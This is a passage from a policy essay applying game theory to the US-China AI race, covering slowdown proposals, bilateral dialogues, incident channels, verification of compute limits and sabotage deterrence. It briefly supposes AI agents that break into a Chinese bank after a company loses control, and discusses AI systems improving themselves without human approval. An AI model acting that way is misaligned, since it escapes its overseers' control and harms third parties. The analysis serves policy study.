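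The angriest reply came from the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, in a blog post published on September 13. Zhang (2026) translates and discusses the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for ChinaTalk. Liu expects AI to match his skill at writing low-level chip code within a year, and he regrets it. But if he slowed down, he reasons, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He is applying the two-case argument of the prisoner's dilemma to his own job.

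Liu does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He compares this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. This worries Zhang because these engineers have more contact with American researchers than almost anyone else in China, and many are concluding that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the Americans.

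Zhang thinks Chinese readers often misjudge why Americans say what they do. Analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls, and look for a coordinated plan against China. They tend to miss that Americans sincerely believe what they say about AI, and that the people who hold these beliefs quarrel with each other. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei believes AI will greatly increase national power and therefore wants democracies to have more of it. The attendee was baffled and asked whether that was really the whole explanation.

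American warnings about AI may also look like a pretext to China's leaders, even when they seem urgent to people in San Francisco. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that people in the United States fit every incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching.

### What the proposal could tell Beijing

Chinese suspicion would be reasonable even if Amodei were sincere. A committed racer in the lead would welcome its rival losing access to chips, and might call for restrictions more readily than a security seeker would. If 95% of committed racers and 80% of security seekers would call for them, trust would fall from 50% to 46%. A short slowdown by a country that is months ahead also reveals little, since it could slow a little and still be in front.

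The proposal also fails Osgood's test that a step should reduce the threat as the rival sees it, because even a Chinese official who believed all of it would expect the American lead to grow. Bauschard warns that a very large lead could make China think its chance to act was running out, and so give it a reason to act before it was too late.

Events after September probably strengthened the suspicion. The Commerce Department's November 16 rule restricted the remote use of chips, as Amodei had asked. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, still only outlined what an American law on the pace of AI might contain. Washington had also acted on safety, through a White House accord that advocated evaluators like Anthropic's across the industry. Even so, Chinese officials could easily conclude that the US was serious about the restrictions but considered the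 slowdown optional.

Some parts of the proposal pass the test, at least partly. Giving outsiders an employee's view of a company exposes any recklessness, so a careless company would be less willing to do it. Altman later said that slowing down had been a real competitive disadvantage. But these acts are evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company can make commitments for the United States. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Beijing can learn little about how the government would behave from an offer that the government openly rejects.

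*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Like the condition he set in September, this suggests stag hunt preferences. It is in some tension with his November essay, in which he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He may not expect the condition to be met, in which case the statement commits him to very little.

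China's own appeals face the same difficulty. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, and after the Shenzhen summit in November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reported that he had asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. These calls don't require China to give up anything or to limit how capable a Chinese model may be. A country that was behind but committed to racing would also want the country ahead to be more cautious. American officials who discount Xi's words for this reason are treating them as Chinese officials treat Amodei's.

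### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted to talk about lifting export controls.

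They also disagreed about who should govern AI. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, and the United States did not endorse that. Still, both sides described the meeting as constructive and said they wanted to continue.

President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, which probably made agreement easier. It also makes the understanding weak evidence that either would slow down on AI, because even a country committed to racing would have good reason not to let software start a nuclear war.

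When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new government dialogue. Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. This is an easier subject than the race, because neither government wants to lose control of these tools to someone else. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails".

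Singer, writing just before that visit, thought the prospects were better than in 2024 because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. Singer wanted the governments to compare testing methods, but rejected "chips for safety", a deal in which America would ease its export controls, as China had sought in Geneva, in return for Chinese safety commitments. Easing the controls would have been a costly signal, but also dangerous if China turned out to be a committed racer.

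At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same terms, so the two sides understood the agreement alike on at least these points. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

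It is less clear that they shared an understanding after Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow much that the first forbids, such as a drone choosing its own target in a small skirmish. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards but gave no details. Xiong's report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes Xi calling for human control of AI in general but mentions no military agreement.

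The AI dialogue may not have met on time. In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

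Some of the measures could change the payoffs of the race. Others could provide information about what the rival is doing or affect beliefs about what it intends.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Information about what each side wants to discuss | Payoffs, and both sides' suspicions |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Beliefs about one catastrophic use of AI | AI development and all other military uses |
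| Agreement in Beijing to hold talks, May 2026 | Beliefs, slightly, about willingness to talk | Payoffs and the pace of development |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Information about risks, and perhaps payoffs as leaders see them | Any penalty for racing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Information after an accident | How fast either side builds |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Beliefs about military AI, if both sides read it alike | The AGI race, and the means of checking |
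| Slowdown and outside evaluators at American companies | Information about those companies | The US government's preferences |
| American chip restrictions | Payoffs, by making American restraint less costly | The benefit of racing alone, and Chinese distrust, which they may deepen |

The dialogue has the most potential because it could change how risky leaders think racing is for their own countries. If experts persuaded both governments that a rushed system was likely to harm whoever built it, the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because both have declared AI essential to their global competition. One or two meetings are unlikely to make such action easier.

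### What the incident channel could do

If American AI agents like the swarm in Amodei's essay broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether a company had lost control of its software or the US government had attacked. An American official could use the channel to tell them it was an accident.

But an attacker would say the same. If Chinese officials thought the two explanations equally likely, and expected such a call in 80% of accidents and 60% of attacks, the call would raise their confidence that it was an accident from 50% to only 57%. If the Americans also sent the agents' activity logs and a way to shut them down, and officials expected this in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, confidence would rise to 89%. What the two sides agree to send is therefore more important than having the line.

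Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in December that the two governments should agree on a definition of an AI accident and decide which ones they must report. Without such a list, a government that hears nothing can't tell whether nothing happened or its rival thought the incident too small to mention.

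According to Berkowitz, some have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. But either side can refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. Each side also has a reason to stay quiet about the accidents its rival would most like to know about, because reporting them may be embarrassing or reveal how capable a secret system is.

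An incident channel could still interrupt a spiral of distrust early by keeping a government from mistaking an accident for hostility, but it would not help a government that correctly believes its rival is racing.

### Unofficial talks and a possible narrow limit

Scientists and former officials can explore ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss arms control. The Financial Times later reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic held private talks with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, a group including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

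These meetings mainly affect what each side knows and believes. Participants learn which dangers the other side's experts take seriously, and can tell officials at home. But attendees tend to be people already worried about safety, so their agreement may be weak evidence of what their governments want. Attending can also bring political criticism, as it did for Bernie Sanders when he shared a panel with Chinese scientists.

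At a forum in Hong Kong in December, senior Chinese experts rejected Amodei and Altman's calls for a general slowdown. Kanchwala reports that Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount". Gong wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside steady innovation.

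Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The Hong Kong replies seem to confirm that China won't. But Gao also said that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's November proposals for American law include speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. These limits are close to Gao's position and the red line from 2024, so experts on the two sides disagree less about this danger than about a slowdown in general.

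A limit on self-improvement alone would require China to give up less than a general slowdown would, and it wouldn't depend on settling the argument over chips. But it would be hard to define, because companies in both countries already use AI to help build their next models. The Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry is dealing with self-improvement now. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit.

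## How restraint could last through repeated dealings and verification

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, such as a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, each would be tempted to break it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a government that secretly races while the other keeps the limit gets 5 instead of 3, and no court can penalise it. But if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating by racing in later rounds. The threat works only if a government cares enough about those rounds and the other side would notice the cheating in time.

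### How much the future has to count

Suppose each government holds back until it sees the other race, and then races permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will end. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after.

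Keeping the limit pays R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it pays T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

Now add a detection lag, so that the other side takes k periods to find out. The cheat collects T for k periods, and the condition becomes

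δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A government now has to give a weight of at least 0.5 to the moment of discovery, which may be far off. With a lag of four periods, δ has to be at least 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that AGI arrives and ends the game, and that a government discounts the future by a further 10% a year. A payoff next year then counts 0.63 times as much as the same payoff now, and cheating must be detected within about 18 months for restraint to last. If the chance of AGI is 50% a year, it must be detected within about 10 months.

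Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every period is still an equilibrium. In effect, each government chooses between two plans, the grim trigger and constant racing. The total payoffs from these plans form a new two-by-two game, shown here for δ = 0.9.

| Detection lag, in periods | Both use the trigger (R) | Racing against the trigger (T) | Both race (P) | The trigger against racing (S) | Confidence needed |
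|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 6% |
| 4 | 30 | 23.8 | 10 | 6.6 | 36% |
| 6 | 30 | 28.7 | 10 | 5.3 | 79% |
| 7 | 30 | 30.9 | 10 | 4.8 | No level is enough |

When detection takes up to six periods, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The last column shows how sure a government must be that its rival is using the trigger strategy for restraint to be its better choice. It needs hardly any trust when detection is quick, but a great deal when detection takes six periods. At seven periods, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

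The number of rounds also has to be uncertain. If both governments knew which round was the last, they would both race in it, since no punishment could follow. Restraint in the round before would then earn no reward, so they would race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A date for AGI that both governments firmly believed in could have this effect.

### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

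The grim trigger is dangerous for real governments because a single false alarm ends restraint for good. Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, a player starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. Tit-for-tat won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other.

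The milder punishment requires more patience. A government that races once and then returns to restraint gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next period, when it holds back while its rival retaliates. It is better off keeping the limit only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ has to be at least 0.67.

Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If both countries are keeping a limit and American analysts mistake an ordinary Chinese data centre for a banned project, the United States races in the next period while China holds back. China then retaliates, while the United States, having seen China's restraint, returns to restraint. The two countries keep taking turns racing, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore restraint on both sides, or it may leave both racing. In the long run, however rare the mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in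 each of the four outcomes and average 2.25.

The usual remedy is to forgive some violations. A patient government that cheats once gains 2 and then loses 3 if its rival retaliates, so a two-thirds chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Its rival could therefore overlook one apparent violation in three, chosen at random. A quarrel that began by mistake would end after an average of two retaliations.

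Mistakes would probably be common under AI limits, because civilian and military data centres look alike and a company might break a limit without telling its government. The new incident channel could clear up some of these mistakes before either side retaliated.

### When a cheat could win before anyone finds out

Retaliation doesn't deter a government that expects to gain a decisive lead before it is caught. Let w be the chance that secret racing succeeds in this way. Suppose the government would then receive 5 in every later period, compared with 1 if it were caught first and 3 if both sides kept to restraint. Even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if 5w + 1(1 − w) were greater than 3, which happens when w is above 50%. If a decisive lead were worth 21 a period, the threshold would fall to 10%.

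Whether repeated dealings can sustain restraint depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, because if one country cheated and gained a decisive lead, the other would have no later round in which to punish it.

A country can also punish cheating with measures outside AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be ready to throttle trade to bring China into a deal on the pace of AI. A similar threat might help keep either country in the deal afterwards. It would not require the injured side to race, but it would be of little use against a country that had already won.

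### Pacing AI to match safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety.

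A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β (beta). If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one paces, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps lowering its profits as before. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the danger of racing, which they express as a single average rate.

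Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety advances half as fast as racing.

| Danger from racing, per year | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| Between 10% and 20% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race regardless. The leading firm gets 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races from the start. As in a stag hunt, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

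Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs. If safety advanced at three quarters of racing speed in this example, they would fall to 5% and 10%. Funding safety research would therefore both reduce the danger directly and make it easier for rivals to agree on a pace. But even very fast safety progress doesn't eliminate the equilibrium in which both race.

The pacing strategy would be awkward for the United States, because the leader has to wait while the follower races until it catches up. Amodei's September proposal instead aimed for a slowdown that preserved the American lead. But Salib thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An arrangement like Fudenberg and Koh's might therefore suit Beijing but be very hard to defend in Washington.

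Starting too late can also rule out pacing. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to danger for too long while waiting for safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models until it releases them. A firm that cheats can race unseen until the release and build up a lead before its rival responds. The table applies their formula to the example above, with future profits discounted at 25% a year.

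| Danger from racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |

Above 20%, pacing can last however long the lag is, and below 10% it can't last at all. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. Amodei's proposal begins with this kind of step.

The model describes firms that care only about profit, though the paper suggests the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In a purely military rivalry, one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so β is close to α. The lower cut-off is then close to zero, and pacing is possible even when the danger is small. The upper cut-off doesn't change, so racing is still possible over the same range, and whether the two sides pace or race depends much more on trust. The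 model also has no finish line, so it leaves out the temptation to race in secret and win before being found out.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out and hopes the other will give up first.

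### What inspectors could count

Verification gives each side a way to check that the other is keeping a limit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral checks that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Chips are the easiest thing to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories, since China is building its own supply chain.

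Finding the chips that companies have already bought is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table gives size in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit.

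| Number of H100s | Power use | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big water chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program that searches satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. These figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

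Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit on training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, centred on the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden cluster would reach these limits in the following times.

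| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to check, because breaking it in secret would take either a very large site or many years. But it allows a thousand times more training compute than the strictest proposal, which sets the limit at 10²⁴. Under that lower limit, a cluster at the edge of what satellites can detect could finish a banned run in three days, long before anyone was likely to find it.

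### Checking what known chips are doing

A registered data centre could still break the rules, so inspectors also need to know what its chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If the owner can prove how 95% of them were used, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is half the strictest limit, so two months of such gaps would add up to a banned run.

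Inspectors could test the owner's records by repeating a sample of the work and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order". They see more promise in restricting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but not enough to join a large training run.

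Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence that could back each other up: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But they expect that a determined state could get around the first three until engineers have developed them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work when staff are loyal.

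Work published in 2026 suggests verification methods are still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites an assessment by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the highest level of assurance, which includes surprise visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to gather raw evidence of what a cluster is doing, but doesn't deal with undeclared chips. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, still called for more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept.

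Verification doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose inspectors have a chance τ (tau) of catching a cheat in each period. With the payoffs used here, keeping the limit is the better choice when

τ ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

If δ is 0.9, an 11% chance of discovery in each period is enough to deter cheating, because a patient government has so much to lose if it is caught. Several unreliable detection methods might together reach that level. This again assumes that a cheating government can't win outright before it is caught.

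### Secret research and better algorithms

Chip limits have a more basic weakness because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. If better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and its building would no longer stand out from a supermarket. A fixed limit on training compute would also allow more capable models every year. Developers could also split a training run across several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites will fail before chip tracking or monitoring of known sites does.

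An agreement might therefore have to restrict research too, which is much harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique could find every cluster of that size.

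A secret research group would face some limits. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need more chips to test them. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes it possible to interview them or reward them for reporting violations. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. These safeguards depend on humans doing the research. As AI takes over more of it, a secret project needs fewer staff who might talk, and its owner can copy an AI researcher far more easily than recruit a human one.

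### Why governments refuse inspections

Governments have seldom agreed to close inspection by a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was cheating, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the other side would see any violation at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal.

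Inspectors also learn things that would help their own country in a war. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors need at least an 11% chance of catching a cheat, but any access that gives them more than a 5% chance also shows them how to disable the inspected country's air defences. Then no level of access works for both sides.

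Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. But limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

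By this reasoning, an agreement to count large data centres should be among the easier ones to reach, since the centres are big and most belong to companies. Inspections of what happens inside them would be much harder to accept. An inspector who copied the files of an unreleased American model could wipe out a lead of six to nine months. China's government keeps more secrets than America's, so inspectors there might discover more that is unrelated to AI.

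Baker and colleagues respond by proposing methods that protect secrets, such as devices that both sides have examined and that report only whether the owner has broken a rule. This is a good answer in principle, but these methods need the most further work. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often make up for missing technology, but such access makes the trade-off worse. For now, the objection is strong against any agreement that depends on seeing inside a data centre and much weaker against one that depends on counting chips.

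According to an article in War on the Rocks, countries have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, which the country cannot refuse. But according to Scher, no member has ever requested such an inspection, so their value in a real dispute is unknown.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race worse

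Information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. In this model, the danger tends to increase as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's.

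When two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the leader's safety level is limited by the size of its lead. If both know that the lead is 0.2, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because otherwise the other team could win by cutting its own safety. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, which reduces the chance to 10%. The table gives averages for this two-team game, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

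| Version of the game | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability from 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Capability from 0 to 1, losing worth half as much as winning | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The United States and China already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so verification would let each learn about the other's. That can raise the danger, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) explains why. A side that learns it is far ahead or far behind may feel free to be careful, while a side that learns the race is close has more reason to take risks.

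*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fell behind tended to develop less safely. Roussel and colleagues suggest that certainty about the outcome might also encourage a front-runner to race.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, each team chooses its level of safety only once. A team can use information to judge how much risk it needs to take to win, but not to respond if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so better information about each other's unreleased models makes pacing easier to sustain. Information is therefore more likely to help when the two sides have a limit to enforce than when they are only racing.

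The two governments could also choose what to reveal. To enforce a cap on chips, American inspectors would need to know how many chips China has, but not how good its best unreleased model is. A limit on self-improvement would be harder to check this way, because an inspector who tests whether a system can redesign itself also learns how capable it is.

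## Threats of sabotage in place of trust

Inspections require a government to let its rival look inside its data centres, which few governments will accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an arrangement that needs less goodwill. Each country would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage any AI project that might bring lasting dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both earlier warned Washington about Chinese AI.

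*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the danger, also described by Katzke and Futerman, that a country would attack a rival's project rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use such power, and even allies would be in danger if the project's owner lost control of the project. For now, other states could stop frontier projects because they are large, expensive and poorly defended.

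On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja want to make the temptation more predictable by having governments say in advance what alarms them, begin with small responses, keep talking and add verification over time. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

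Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack. Under MAIM, it acts first, against a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. (In Tan's model, pre-emption means deploying one's own system before the rival does.)

### How an expected strike changes the payoffs

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 3. Suppose that if a country races alone, its rival sabotages the project with probability s, leaving the country with 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − s) on average, which is less than joint restraint when s is above 40%.

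| Chance of a strike | Racing alone (T) | Joint restraint (R) | Game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt | 33% |

A believable threat can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but each side still needs some confidence that the other will hold back, because racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. If a successful strike also rescued the country that had held back, leaving it with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the confidence needed would fall from 50% to 29% at a 60% chance of a strike.

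These figures assume that a strike ends the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay it. If a racer could still expect a payoff of 2 after a strike, the chance of a strike would have to be above 67% to deter racing. If it could still expect 3, even a certain strike wouldn't be enough.

MIRI's essay draws partly on tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. Both teams kept developing AI, but more slowly, and the essay reports no case in which sabotage stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a rival is useful in itself, and that the rival would have to spend on defence money that could have gone into research.

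A heavier punishment could deter racing even if it were less likely. If a strike led to a wider war that left the racer with −4, a 22% chance of that outcome would be enough to remove the gain from racing alone. But MIRI warns that threatening anything beyond the AI project makes uncontrolled escalation more likely, and the country making the threat would be in that war too.

### When both sides sabotage anyway

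Sabotage can also become routine without deterring anyone. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the model, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI adds 4 to each country's growth, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 3. Each government judges its success by its own growth minus half of its rival's. The American payoff is listed first.

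| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| US sabotages | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each country gains 0.5 from sabotage whatever the other does, because it gives up 1 and counts half of the damage to its rival, or 1.5, as a gain. Both therefore sabotage, and their growth falls to zero. Cooperating doesn't protect a country, because its rival sabotages it anyway. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, both sides sabotaged and both kept going, which looks more like this outcome than like deterrence.

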